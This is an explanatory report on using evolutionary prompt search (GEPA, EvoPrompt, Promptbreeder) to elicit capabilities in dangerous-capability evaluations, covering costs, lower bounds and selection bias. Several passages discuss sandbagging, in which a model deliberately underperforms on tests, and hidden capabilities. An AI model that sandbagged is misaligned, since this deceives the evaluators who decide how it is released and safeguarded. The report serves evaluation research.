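# Evolutionary Prompt Search in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: What Hand-Written Prompts Miss and What a Better Score Proves

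## Why a model's score depends on the prompt

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which take in text and produce text. With suitable software, they can also run programs, browse the web and work on one task for hours. The text that sets the model its task is called the prompt, and the same model can fail a task under one prompt and pass it under another. In evolutionary prompt search, evaluators leave part of the writing to a program that varies the prompt, scores each variant on test tasks and keeps the better ones. How much evaluators learn about a model this way depends on what a test score means.

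### The tests and the decisions that rest on them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of dangerous-capability evaluation. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and argues that test results should inform whether a developer trains a model, whether it releases it and how tightly it guards it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an ordinary benchmark usually tests only whether a model can perform certain tasks, while a dangerous-capability evaluation also has to establish how that performance changes a credible path to harm.

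Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and governments and nonprofits run them too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The nonprofit METR tests public models for abilities that could speed up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

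OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguard requirements on evaluation results. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what the safeguards for a Critical model must be.

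On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the upper threshold, Critical, for cyber capabilities, and it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a separate security incident, in addition to test results, as a reason for the slowdown. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published September 1, that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

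The prompt matters most when developers use low scores as evidence that a model is safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they do this. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they have already judged safe to release, developers may conclude that the new one is acceptable too. If it lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as competence in laboratory work, they may conclude that the bottleneck still prevents people from building a weapon. In the most expensive kind of test, novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task with and without the model, and a small difference between the groups is treated as evidence of safety. A badly chosen prompt makes the model look safer in all three cases.

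Developers sometimes take precautions when tests leave it uncertain whether a model is dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

### Elicitation, from a reworded prompt to further training

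Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. Under-elicitation is testing a model in a way that makes it look less capable than it is. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. If that is even roughly right, a carelessly tested model can score like a much smaller one.

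The cheapest way to raise a model's score is to reword the prompt. An evaluator can state the goal more clearly, suggest a plan or tell the model to check its work. The evaluator can also put a few worked examples before the real problem to give the model a pattern to follow, which costs slightly more. Step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes every answer longer and therefore more expensive.

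Giving the model tools takes more engineering. An evaluator may provide a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, usually through a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and lets the model continue. Repeated attempts take little ingenuity but a lot of computing, because the evaluator runs the model many times on the same task and counts the successes or picks the best answer. Fine-tuning, the most invasive method, trains the model further, changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders often lack the access this requires. The result is also harder to interpret, because evaluators cannot always tell whether the extra training revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

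This order is only rough, since a thousand attempts at a long task may well use more compute than a short fine-tuning run. Prompt search belongs at the low end in terms of the access it needs. It is gradient-free, meaning that it uses only the model's outputs and their scores, and it changes only text. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step are also text, so a search can vary those along with the wording. Its compute use is closer to that of repeated attempts, because it has to test every candidate prompt on actual tasks. The usual alternative is a hand-written prompt, which a person writes and finalizes before the test.

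A change in the test setup can greatly change a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. Another team ran the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them with a single attempt and all of them with several. The case proves that a published score can be far too low, but it is weak evidence about prompt wording, because the new scaffold changed much more than the wording.

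A model's score also depends on its budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a set of health questions, though, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Something similar may be true of other kinds of elicitation. If so, a gain on one kind of task is a poor guide to the gain on another.

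A score therefore describes a model together with its setup. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Its audit of academic papers suggests that readers often cannot reconstruct that configuration. Among full-text articles that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. The audited papers come from fields such as medicine, law and education, so the figure does not describe specialist safety evaluators.

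### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Suppose an evaluator asks a small model to multiply 347 by 68 and reply with only the number, and the model gets it wrong. The evaluator then repeats the question but asks the model to write out the partial products first. The model writes 347 × 60 = 20,820 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then adds them to get 23,596, which is correct. Only the prompt changed between the two attempts. The model can do this multiplication when it has room for the working, but an evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that it could not.

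*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if at least one reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit the capability. The capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if such a prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it. Under these definitions, possession is fairly easy to demonstrate, because one good prompt is enough. Showing that a model does not possess a capability is much harder, because it requires ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

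A zero in a table of test results has at least five possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task. It may be able to do it, but not under that prompt, as with the multiplication. It may refuse because its developer trained it to decline requests that look harmful. It may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test; Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in experiments. Or the evaluator may have stopped too early. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

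For this reason, evaluators describe a model's score as a lower bound on its capability, meaning that the model can do at least that well and possibly better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Lab Watch.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, go further and argue that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model optimally, and a new scaffold or further training may let the model succeed where it failed before. They seem right that failures cannot prove an upper bound, but failures still carry information. Failure after months of varied effort is stronger evidence of inability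 than failure under one hasty prompt. AISI tries to measure this difference by raising the budget and checking whether the model continues to reach harder tasks. If performance levels off, that is some evidence of a ceiling, but only for the prompts and tools in use, since a different prompt might lead to further gains.

How much this matters depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, evaluators need to elicit at least as much from a model as an attacker would, but not its true maximum. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises matching the elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant adversaries. Barnett and Thiergart accept that standard in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet it, especially when the adversary is a state. The standard is less reassuring if the worry is a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human has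 managed to elicit.

A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the problems in a real attack come from outside it, so the score may not carry over. The format of a question can also supply part of the answer. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, first unaided and then with a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions give evidence of how well the reader knows geography, but a right answer to the second is a weaker achievement.

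Prompts raise the same difficulty, which is why the definition of possessing a capability contains the word "reasonable". For a test of translating French words into English, Greenblatt and colleagues would allow a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French-English dictionary. With the dictionary in the prompt, a good score would no longer show that the model knows French. It is harder to say whether a long prompt full of hints about method is reasonable, and an automatic search might well produce such a prompt.

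### Ability and willingness

Evaluators distinguish capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, whether it will. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) agree that a risk assessment needs both. A model with a dangerous skill and no inclination to use it is still dangerous in the hands of someone who can persuade or retrain it.

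Capability tests are meant to measure what a model can do, and a model's unwillingness can hide that. A refusal on a hacking task reflects the developer's safety training, not whether the model can hack. Some developers therefore keep versions of their models with weaker refusals, purely for assessment. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake, whereas a refusal is visible. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model can and does sandbag, the company should either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a conservatively high level of ability.

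Researchers also use automated prompt search to test whether a model's refusals hold, but that measures its safeguards, not its ability. The two uses are easy to confuse because a prompt can raise a score in either way. If a new prompt takes a model from 20% to 50% on a set of hacking tasks, it may have helped the model plan better, or it may only have stopped the model from refusing. Both changes matter for a release decision, but only better planning shows that the new wording helped the model use its skill.

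Studies of evolutionary prompt search therefore need to establish how much hand-written prompts miss and what a higher score found by search proves. Beating a careless prompt shows little, so the search should be compared with prompts that competent people wrote with some effort, preferably using equal resources. If a model solves a task beyond doubt, that proves it can solve the task under that prompt. But a percentage score is a noisy estimate, and a search reports the best of many such estimates, some of which are high partly by luck.

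## How evolutionary prompt search works and what it costs

Evolutionary prompt search is based on genetic algorithms, a family of optimization methods modelled on natural selection. The evaluator needs a set of tasks, an automatic way to score the answers, and a budget for running the model many times, but does not have to know why one wording works better than another.

### The loop

Suppose the tasks are three-digit multiplications. The evaluator supplies a few starting prompts, or seeds, which form the first population. One seed might be "Write out the partial products," and another "Estimate the answer first, then compare." The program then creates variants. Mutation alters a single prompt, perhaps by rewording it or adding an instruction. Crossover combines two prompts, and here it could produce one with both instructions. Most recent methods use a language model to write the variants,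 because the random, piecemeal edits of traditional genetic algorithms tend to turn English into nonsense.

The program scores each new prompt by running the model with it on validation tasks. If the model solves 11 and 12 of 20 multiplications with the two seed prompts and 15 with their offspring, the offspring stays in the population and will probably become a parent. The program discards weak prompts, although many methods keep a few for variety, since a low-scoring prompt may contain one useful instruction. The loop ends when the budget runs out, after a set number of rounds, or when scores stop rising. The program returns the prompt with the best validation score, and a careful evaluator then runs that prompt once on a held-out test set.

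Written as a formula, the aim is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),\,m)\big]\quad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

Here π is a prompt, x is a task drawn from the task distribution 𝒯, and m is the information the scorer needs, such as the correct answer. Φ(x; π) is the model's output on the task with that prompt, and μ is the output's score, from 0 to 1. The search looks for the prompt with the highest expected score on tasks from 𝒯, in at most B runs of the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that also lets the model's weights change.

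The expected score can't be observed directly, so the search estimates it by averaging scores over the validation tasks. Part of the winning prompt's score may therefore be due to luck, a problem called selection bias. The budget B excludes calls to the language model that writes the variants, but these usually add little, because a variant takes one or two calls to write and dozens or hundreds to score.

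### Early methods, 2022 to 2023

In *GPS*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied a genetic algorithm to prompts before chat models were in wide use. They started from hand-written prompts for T0, a language model trained on many kinds of instruction. To create variants, they translated prompts into 11 other languages and back, had a model fill in blanked-out words, or asked a model to restate a sentence. They tested each candidate on only 32 labelled examples. After six rounds, they re-ranked the best prompts from every round.

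The search raised average accuracy on ten language tasks from 57.5% to 60.1%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same small data set reached 61.7%, so the search achieved roughly three fifths of that gain without changing the weights. The ranking of prompts is coarse, because with 32 examples a single answer changes a prompt's score by about three percentage points.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-3.5, for the variation step, with written instructions for crossover and mutation. In the genetic version of the method, a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Prompts scoring 60%, 50% and 40% would have chances of 40%, 33% and 27%. Another version asks the language model to find where two prompts differ and change only those parts, on the reasoning that whatever good prompts share is probably worth keeping.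 The model then blends the result with the best prompt so far.

On seven text-classification tasks with the small model Alpaca-7B, standard hand-written instructions averaged 71.1%, and prompts from the better version of EvoPrompt averaged 77.1%. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, the largest gain was 25 points, but the average was only 3.5. Guo and colleagues chose the prompts for the reasoning tasks using questions from the test set, which may have inflated the gains if they did not exclude those questions from the final scoring.

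They also varied the starting population on one task. Searches that began with the ten worst available prompts ended at 47.8%, and those that began with the ten best ended at 49.6%, so evolution evidently does not fully make up for a poor start.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for mutating prompts. Each member of the population carries its own mutation instruction, which a language model sometimes rewrites. In each selection tournament, the program draws two members and replaces the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. *SePO* (2026) points out that people wrote the instruction for rewriting the mutation instructions, and that it stays fixed. SePO instead evolves the prompt of the agent that does the rewriting, then reuses that agent on new tasks.

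Some of the prompts Promptbreeder found would be hard to predict. On a set of school mathematics problems, its best prompt without worked examples was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9%. An earlier automatic method had reached 80.2% with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. On hate-speech detection, two long evolved prompts used in sequence scored 89%, against 80% for a hand-designed prompt. But the hand-designed prompt was a single short instruction, so the comparison shows little about what a skilled prompt writer would have missed.

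### GEPA: learning from written records

The early methods mostly reduce a prompt's performance to a number, such as 12 out of 20, which doesn't show why the other eight attempts failed. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) has a language model read the full record of some attempts and work out what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues designed it for systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. One call might write a search query, another summarize the documents, and another compose the answer.

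GEPA divides the available tasks into two groups. Failures on the feedback tasks supply material for new prompts, while the validation tasks serve only to rank candidates. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the pool of candidates and chooses one of its prompts to revise.
2. It runs the system on three feedback tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
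3. A scoring function returns a number for each attempt, along with written feedback such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents the system failed to find.
4. A language model reads the current prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
5. The system attempts the same three tasks again. If the total score has not improved, the program discards the revision.
6. If the score has improved, the program runs the new candidate on every validation task and adds it to the pool.

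The small-batch gate in step 5 saves many rollouts: a rejected revision uses only six, whereas a full validation uses 300 on several of the benchmarks. But the gate is crude and can reject useful revisions. Suppose a revision fixes one failing task in ten and harms none. If all three tasks in the batch were failing before, the revision will show no improvement about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the program will discard it.

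The second half of GEPA's name, "Pareto", refers to how it chooses a parent. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. In optimization, the set of options that no other option dominates is called a Pareto front. GEPA records which candidates score best on each validation task and removes any that another candidate dominates. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, with each candidate's chances proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best.

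Suppose there are four validation tasks. Prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 4, and prompt C solves only 2. The search drops C because A solves task 2 and others as well. A is among the best prompts on three tasks and B on two, so A has a 60% chance of being chosen for revision and B has a 40% chance. A search that always revised the top scorer would never return to B, even though B is the only prompt that solves task 4.

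GEPA's Pareto rule for choosing which prompts to revise appears to improve its results. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with other selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the seed prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for choosing among the top four.

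GEPA has an optional form of crossover called Merge. It finds two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different prompts within the system, and combines the improved parts. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Merge raised the six-task average from 65.2% to 66.4%. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.9% to 52.4%, and on one task the merged system did worse than the seed. Merge has nothing to combine when a system has only one prompt, so it left the scores on the two mathematics benchmarks unchanged.

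### GEPA's results and its starting point

The six tasks were answering questions from several documents, checking facts, obeying formatting constraints, keeping private information from an outside model, and solving two sets of mathematics problems. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights, and with MIPROv2, an optimizer that selects instructions and worked examples together. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2% with the seed prompts, 47.8% with MIPROv2, 48.9% with GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA.

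GEPA beat GRPO by an average of six percentage points, according to the conference version of the paper (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *GEPA*), which corrects an earlier figure of 6%. Its largest lead was 19 points, on questions that require several documents. GRPO won on the AIME competition problems, 38% to 32%. Agrawal and colleagues mostly used a form of GRPO that trains only a small set of added weights, though a check with full fine-tuning on one task showed a similar gap. A longer or better-tuned training run might have closed the gap, so the result does not establish that prompts beat further training in general.

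Averaged over all six tasks, GEPA scores 7.0 points higher than MIPROv2 with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 points higher with GPT-4.1 Mini. The abstract also reports a lead of more than 10 points, which is true of some individual tasks but not of the average.

GEPA started from simple seed prompts, and this is the most important detail for an evaluator who wants to know what hand-written prompts miss. The seed for one stage of the question-answering system told the model only to take the question and a summary and produce a query. The evolved prompt explained the purpose of the stage, warned against paraphrasing the original question, and suggested looking for entities that the first search had missed. A person who had read a few dozen failures could have written much of this. The experiments show that search greatly improves a minimal prompt, but not how much it would improve an expert's best attempt.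 The two models in these comparisons are also well behind the current frontier.

The reflecting model in GEPA has a standing instruction to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", and it is supposed to write those facts into the prompt. This is sensible when building a product, but in a test of what a model knows, it resembles supplying the French-English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues would not allow in a translation test. An evaluator would have to read the winning prompt to see whether it contains advice on method or pieces of the answer.

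Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for prompts that lower the score while still describing the task correctly. The search added irrelevant trivia to the prompt, which cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME problems from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the 10% score badly understated its mathematical ability.

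### What each kind of access permits

An outside evaluator often has access to a model only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns outputs, while the developer keeps the weights. EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder and GEPA can all run with this access. GEPA benefits when the reflecting model can read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. If the developer withholds the reasoning, the reflecting model has less information, but the evaluator can still use the outputs and any feedback from the scoring function.

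Sometimes an evaluator gets only an overall score for each prompt, with no record of which questions the model got wrong. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) built a search for this situation in *Embedding by Elicitation*. Their program uses a language model to describe the prompts along a few meaningful dimensions, fits a statistical model that predicts scores from those dimensions, and uses the predictions to decide what kind of prompt to try next. In tests on ten tasks, it did better overall than the other methods working under the same restriction. A version of this could suit an evaluator whose test runs inside a developer's own systems and who receives only totals. Each search had a budget of 30 evaluations, and each evaluation covered 250 to 500 questions, so one search used 7,500 to 15,000 rollouts.

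An evaluator with access to the model's weights can use a soft prompt instead of text. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt is a sequence of embeddings that the evaluator inserts directly, and it need not correspond to any words. A program finds a good soft prompt by repeatedly calculating how a small change in each number would affect the model's error and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, but here it changes only the soft prompt and not the weights.

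*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by the length of the soft prompt needed to bring it out. The model is close to the behaviour if one token is enough, and the behaviour may be out of reach for any input if even a long soft prompt fails. In one test, a model with 70 million parameters learned to repeat a one-token string almost perfectly from a four-token soft prompt. Nordby also argues that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide its workings from a soft prompt, but concedes in a footnote that the optimizer may fail to find them. The experiments used small models and simple tasks, so that argument remains untested on anything like a current system.

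Optimizing a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights and input embeddings, so Nordby recommends the technique to developers and the third-party evaluators they authorize. Evaluators can't read a soft prompt to check whether it gives away an answer, or try it on a model they can access only through an API. Gradient-based optimization also doesn't guarantee a higher score than genetic search. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, soft prompts averaged 58.6% and genetic search averaged 60.1%, probably in part because the gradient method had to set aside half of its 32 examples for validation.

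### From 24,000 rollouts to a bill

Claims that prompt search is efficient are usually based on a comparison with reinforcement learning. In the GEPA experiments, the reinforcement learning method, GRPO, used 24,000 rollouts per task, and according to the abstract, GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. The 35-fold figure comes from the benchmark on formatting constraints, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts.

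The factor of 35 counts only the first 678 rollouts. The search on that task continued to 3,593, and an evaluator has to keep searching to find out whether a better prompt will turn up. Across the six tasks, the full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, and the mean of 3,936 was about a sixth of GRPO's total. The factor of 35 also comes from the task with the smallest gain over the seed, 1.7 points, or about five of the 294 test questions.

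These searches use most of their rollouts to rank prompts on validation tasks. One search found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, enough for at most two full passes through its 300 validation tasks, so by then it had tested only the seed prompt and one revision on the full set. Agrawal and colleagues count between 79 and 737 rollouts on feedback tasks before each search reached its best result, and the rest were used for validation.

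Evolutionary prompt search costs little on short tasks. In EvoPrompt, Guo and colleagues ran ten prompts per round for ten rounds on 200 questions, for a total of 20,000 rollouts. They report only 4 to 7 million tokens per search, or about 300 per rollout. GEPA's searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six tasks, or about $14 each.

Search costs much more on agent tasks. No tested model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so one attempt uses more tokens than several complete EvoPrompt searches. The table estimates the cost of a search for three kinds of rollout, using the headline figure of 686 rollouts and GEPA's mean budget of 3,936. The token count in the first row comes from EvoPrompt, and the one in the last row comes from AISI. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions, including a price of $1 per million tokens.

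| Kind of task | One rollout | 686 rollouts | 3,936 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line question | 300 tokens, 5 seconds | $0.21, 57 minutes | $1.18, 5.5 hours |
| Short agent task | 100,000 tokens, 10 minutes | $69, 4.8 days | $394, 27 days |
| Agent task lasting hours | 30 million tokens, 5 hours | $20,600, 143 days | $118,000, 820 days |

These times are for running one attempt after another. Running attempts in parallel shortens the search only up to a point, because GEPA cannot revise a prompt until the results are in. Each accepted revision requires a run on the feedback tasks, then a second run with the new prompt, then validation. If each attempt lasts five hours, one cycle takes 15 hours even with unlimited machines, and ten cycles take more than six days.

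In practice an evaluator would have far fewer than 300 long tasks. GEPA uses roughly V × (1 + k) + 6a rollouts, where V is the number of validation tasks, k the number of accepted revisions and a the number of attempted ones. With 20 validation tasks, 10 accepted revisions and 30 attempts, the total is 220 + 180 = 400 rollouts. At 30 million tokens each, these still cost $12,000 and take 2,000 machine-hours. GEPA would also be comparing prompts on only 20 tasks, where a single success changes the score by five percentage points.

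A developer could easily afford this for a major release, but it could use up a small outside group's whole testing budget. The same 400 rollouts could instead cover 20 attempts at each of the 20 tasks with a good hand-written prompt. Shorter tasks allow much smaller budgets, and researchers have studied what attackers could gain on hacking exercises with only 8 GPU-hours.

### Published ways of cutting the cost

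Validation takes most of the budget, so most proposals for saving calls start there. *GAAPO* (2025) gives the example of 50 prompts and 50 validation questions. Testing every prompt on every question takes 2,500 calls. Successive halving tests all the prompts on a fifth of the questions, drops the weakest 40%, and repeats the process with the remaining prompts on a new batch, for about 1,200 calls in total. Another method uses the results so far to choose which prompts to test further, and needs about 1,500. Both may drop a good prompt early because it happened to do badly on one batch.

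*CRAFT* (2026) sorts the validation tasks into eight groups of similar questions and uses one group per round, which cuts validation calls by a factor of eight. A prompt's score then depends partly on which groups it was tested on. *LEVI* (2026) builds a smaller benchmark from questions that separate good prompts from bad ones, since a question that every prompt answers correctly doesn't help rank them. The program must first run a range of prompts on a larger set to choose those questions. The comparison that supports LEVI's selection rule scored 24 prompts on 150 problems. Those 3,600 scores are nearly an average GEPA budget, so the approach saves work only when the evaluator can reuse the smaller benchmark or already has old results.

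When the evaluation budget is tight, testing more prompts means testing each one less thoroughly. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that GEPA, given 1,500 evaluations, explores about 7 candidates with 200 validation tasks and about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight paired comparisons, which covered GEPA and one other method. RoboPhD uses no separate validation set and ranks candidates by competition on the training tasks. This increases the risk of overfitting, which means finding prompts that suit those tasks and few others.

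*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) generates a pool of 100 prompts using only small-batch checks, then runs full validation on 20 of them, compared with 30 in its GEPA runs. This saves a third of the validation, but not necessarily a third of the total, because the paper counts the rollouts that built the pool separately. Between them, the method's variants led on seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the 20 prompts at random worked about as well as choosing them with a trained predictor. The method can also reduce waiting, since many revisions can run in parallel. *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grieβhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025) combines evaluation that uses less compute with a language model that checks whether each new prompt is a sensible result of the requested change.

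An evaluator can also end the search itself sooner. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a rule that ends evolution once improvement stops. In three comparisons with full-length runs, the difference in test performance was within the margin of error. On a mathematics benchmark, the rule stopped the search well before the full run produced a worse result.

Cutting individual attempts short also reduces the cost of a search. *StopLoss* (2026) predicts which agent runs will fail and stops them. In one setting it preserved 99.0% of the runs that would have succeeded, but reduced the cost per solved task by only 4.5%. In another it reduced the cost by 30.6% and lost 8.4% of the successes. A company automating routine work might accept that trade, but an evaluator looking for a single success at a dangerous task has more to lose, since a rare successful run may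 look like a failure for most of its length. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops runs early and estimates how they would have ended, partly from other agents' past attempts. Those estimates may be good enough for ranking prompts, but a predicted success does not show that the model can do the task.

The cheapest option may be to search on a different model. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini with unchanged prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B, the average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. More than half of the 9.0-point gain came from one benchmark, which rose by 27.7 points, while the other five rose by 5.3 on average. An evaluator could therefore search on a cheap model and run the expensive one only for a final test. However, a small model may fail for different reasons than a large one, so prompts that help the small model could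 be useless to the large one.

These techniques mostly save a factor of 1.5 to 8, but moving from a one-line question to a long agent task multiplies the tokens per rollout by 100,000. For the longest tasks, evaluators will probably have to test only a handful of prompts, or search on shorter tasks and hope the winning prompt still helps on tasks that take hours.

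## Statistical evidence: when the best score found is a lower bound

A search ends with the prompt that scored highest on the validation tasks. Whether its score is a lower bound on the model's capability depends on what the evaluator claims. One verified success proves that the model solved a particular task. But the claim that it solves 60% of such tasks also covers tasks it has never attempted, so the evaluator needs a held-out test set and a margin of error to support it.

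### A solved task and a success rate

Suppose a model has to break into a practice server and return a long secret string stored there. If it returns the right string, it almost certainly got in, because the string is too long to guess. This is true even if the model failed under the first 499 prompts and succeeded under the next one.

The same reasoning fails on tasks that a model can pass by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. If nine prompts lead to nine independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%, so a search that counted any success would credit the model with solving nearly every question. One success is proof only if the evaluator has a verifier (an automatic check that reliably detects whether the model solved the task) and chance alone would almost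 never satisfy it.

The evaluator also can't infer much about reliability from one success. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts can do the task, and that may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry in private. It is much less useful to an attacker who would be exposed by the first failure.

To estimate the success rate of the best prompt found, the evaluator runs it on tasks the search never used. If the model solves 60 of 100, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it solves at least about 52% of tasks of that kind with that prompt. If it solves 12 of 20, the figure drops to about 42%. Since a better prompt may exist, either figure is also a lower bound on capability.

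The winning validation score isn't a reliable lower bound on what the model can achieve, because the highest of many noisy scores exceeds, on average, the true success rate of even the best prompt in the pool. The score may still be lower than what the model could achieve with some untried prompt, but we can't conclude that from the score alone.

Inflated scores would exaggerate how much hand-written prompts miss. They could also make a model tested by search look more capable than an older one tested by hand, even if the two were equally capable. These problems would remain even for an evaluator who might tolerate some inflation on the grounds that overestimating a dangerous model is safer than underestimating it.

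### The size of the false gain

Selection bias affects anyone who compares prompts on labelled data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that choosing the highest-scoring prompt favours prompts that were lucky in the sample. Suppose a search tries nine prompts that are exactly as good as the seed. On any 100 tasks, some will do slightly better than the seed by luck and others slightly worse, and the search will return the one that scored highest.

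Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give an approximation for the gain that luck alone produces:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\hat{\Delta}_i\Big]\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here k is the number of candidate prompts, n is the number of validation tasks, and Δ̂ᵢ is the measured gain of candidate i over the seed. The program compares each candidate with the seed task by task, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score, which is small when the two prompts mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. The fraction σ/√n is the standard error of one candidate's average gain, and the last factor accounts for taking the best of k candidates.

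One of their searches ran GEPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. It had σ = 0.181, n = 100 and k = 9. The standard error is 0.181/10, or 1.8 percentage points, and √(2 ln 9) is about 2.1, so the expected false gain is about 3.8 points. The winning prompt gained 1.3 points on the validation tasks, which chance alone could easily produce. On held-out tasks, it scored 0.8 points below the seed.

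The false gain depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves it, whereas going from 9 candidates to 81 raises it by only 41%.

The formula assumes that errors are roughly normal, that candidates are independent of one another, and that none is truly better than the seed. Giummarra and colleagues call it an order-of-magnitude heuristic. A search usually produces rewrites of rewrites, which tend to succeed and fail together, so the effective number of independent candidates is smaller than k. The factor √(2 ln k) is also accurate only for large k. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the correct value is 1.03. For nine, the correct value is about 1.49, which lowers the estimate from 3.8 points to 2.7.

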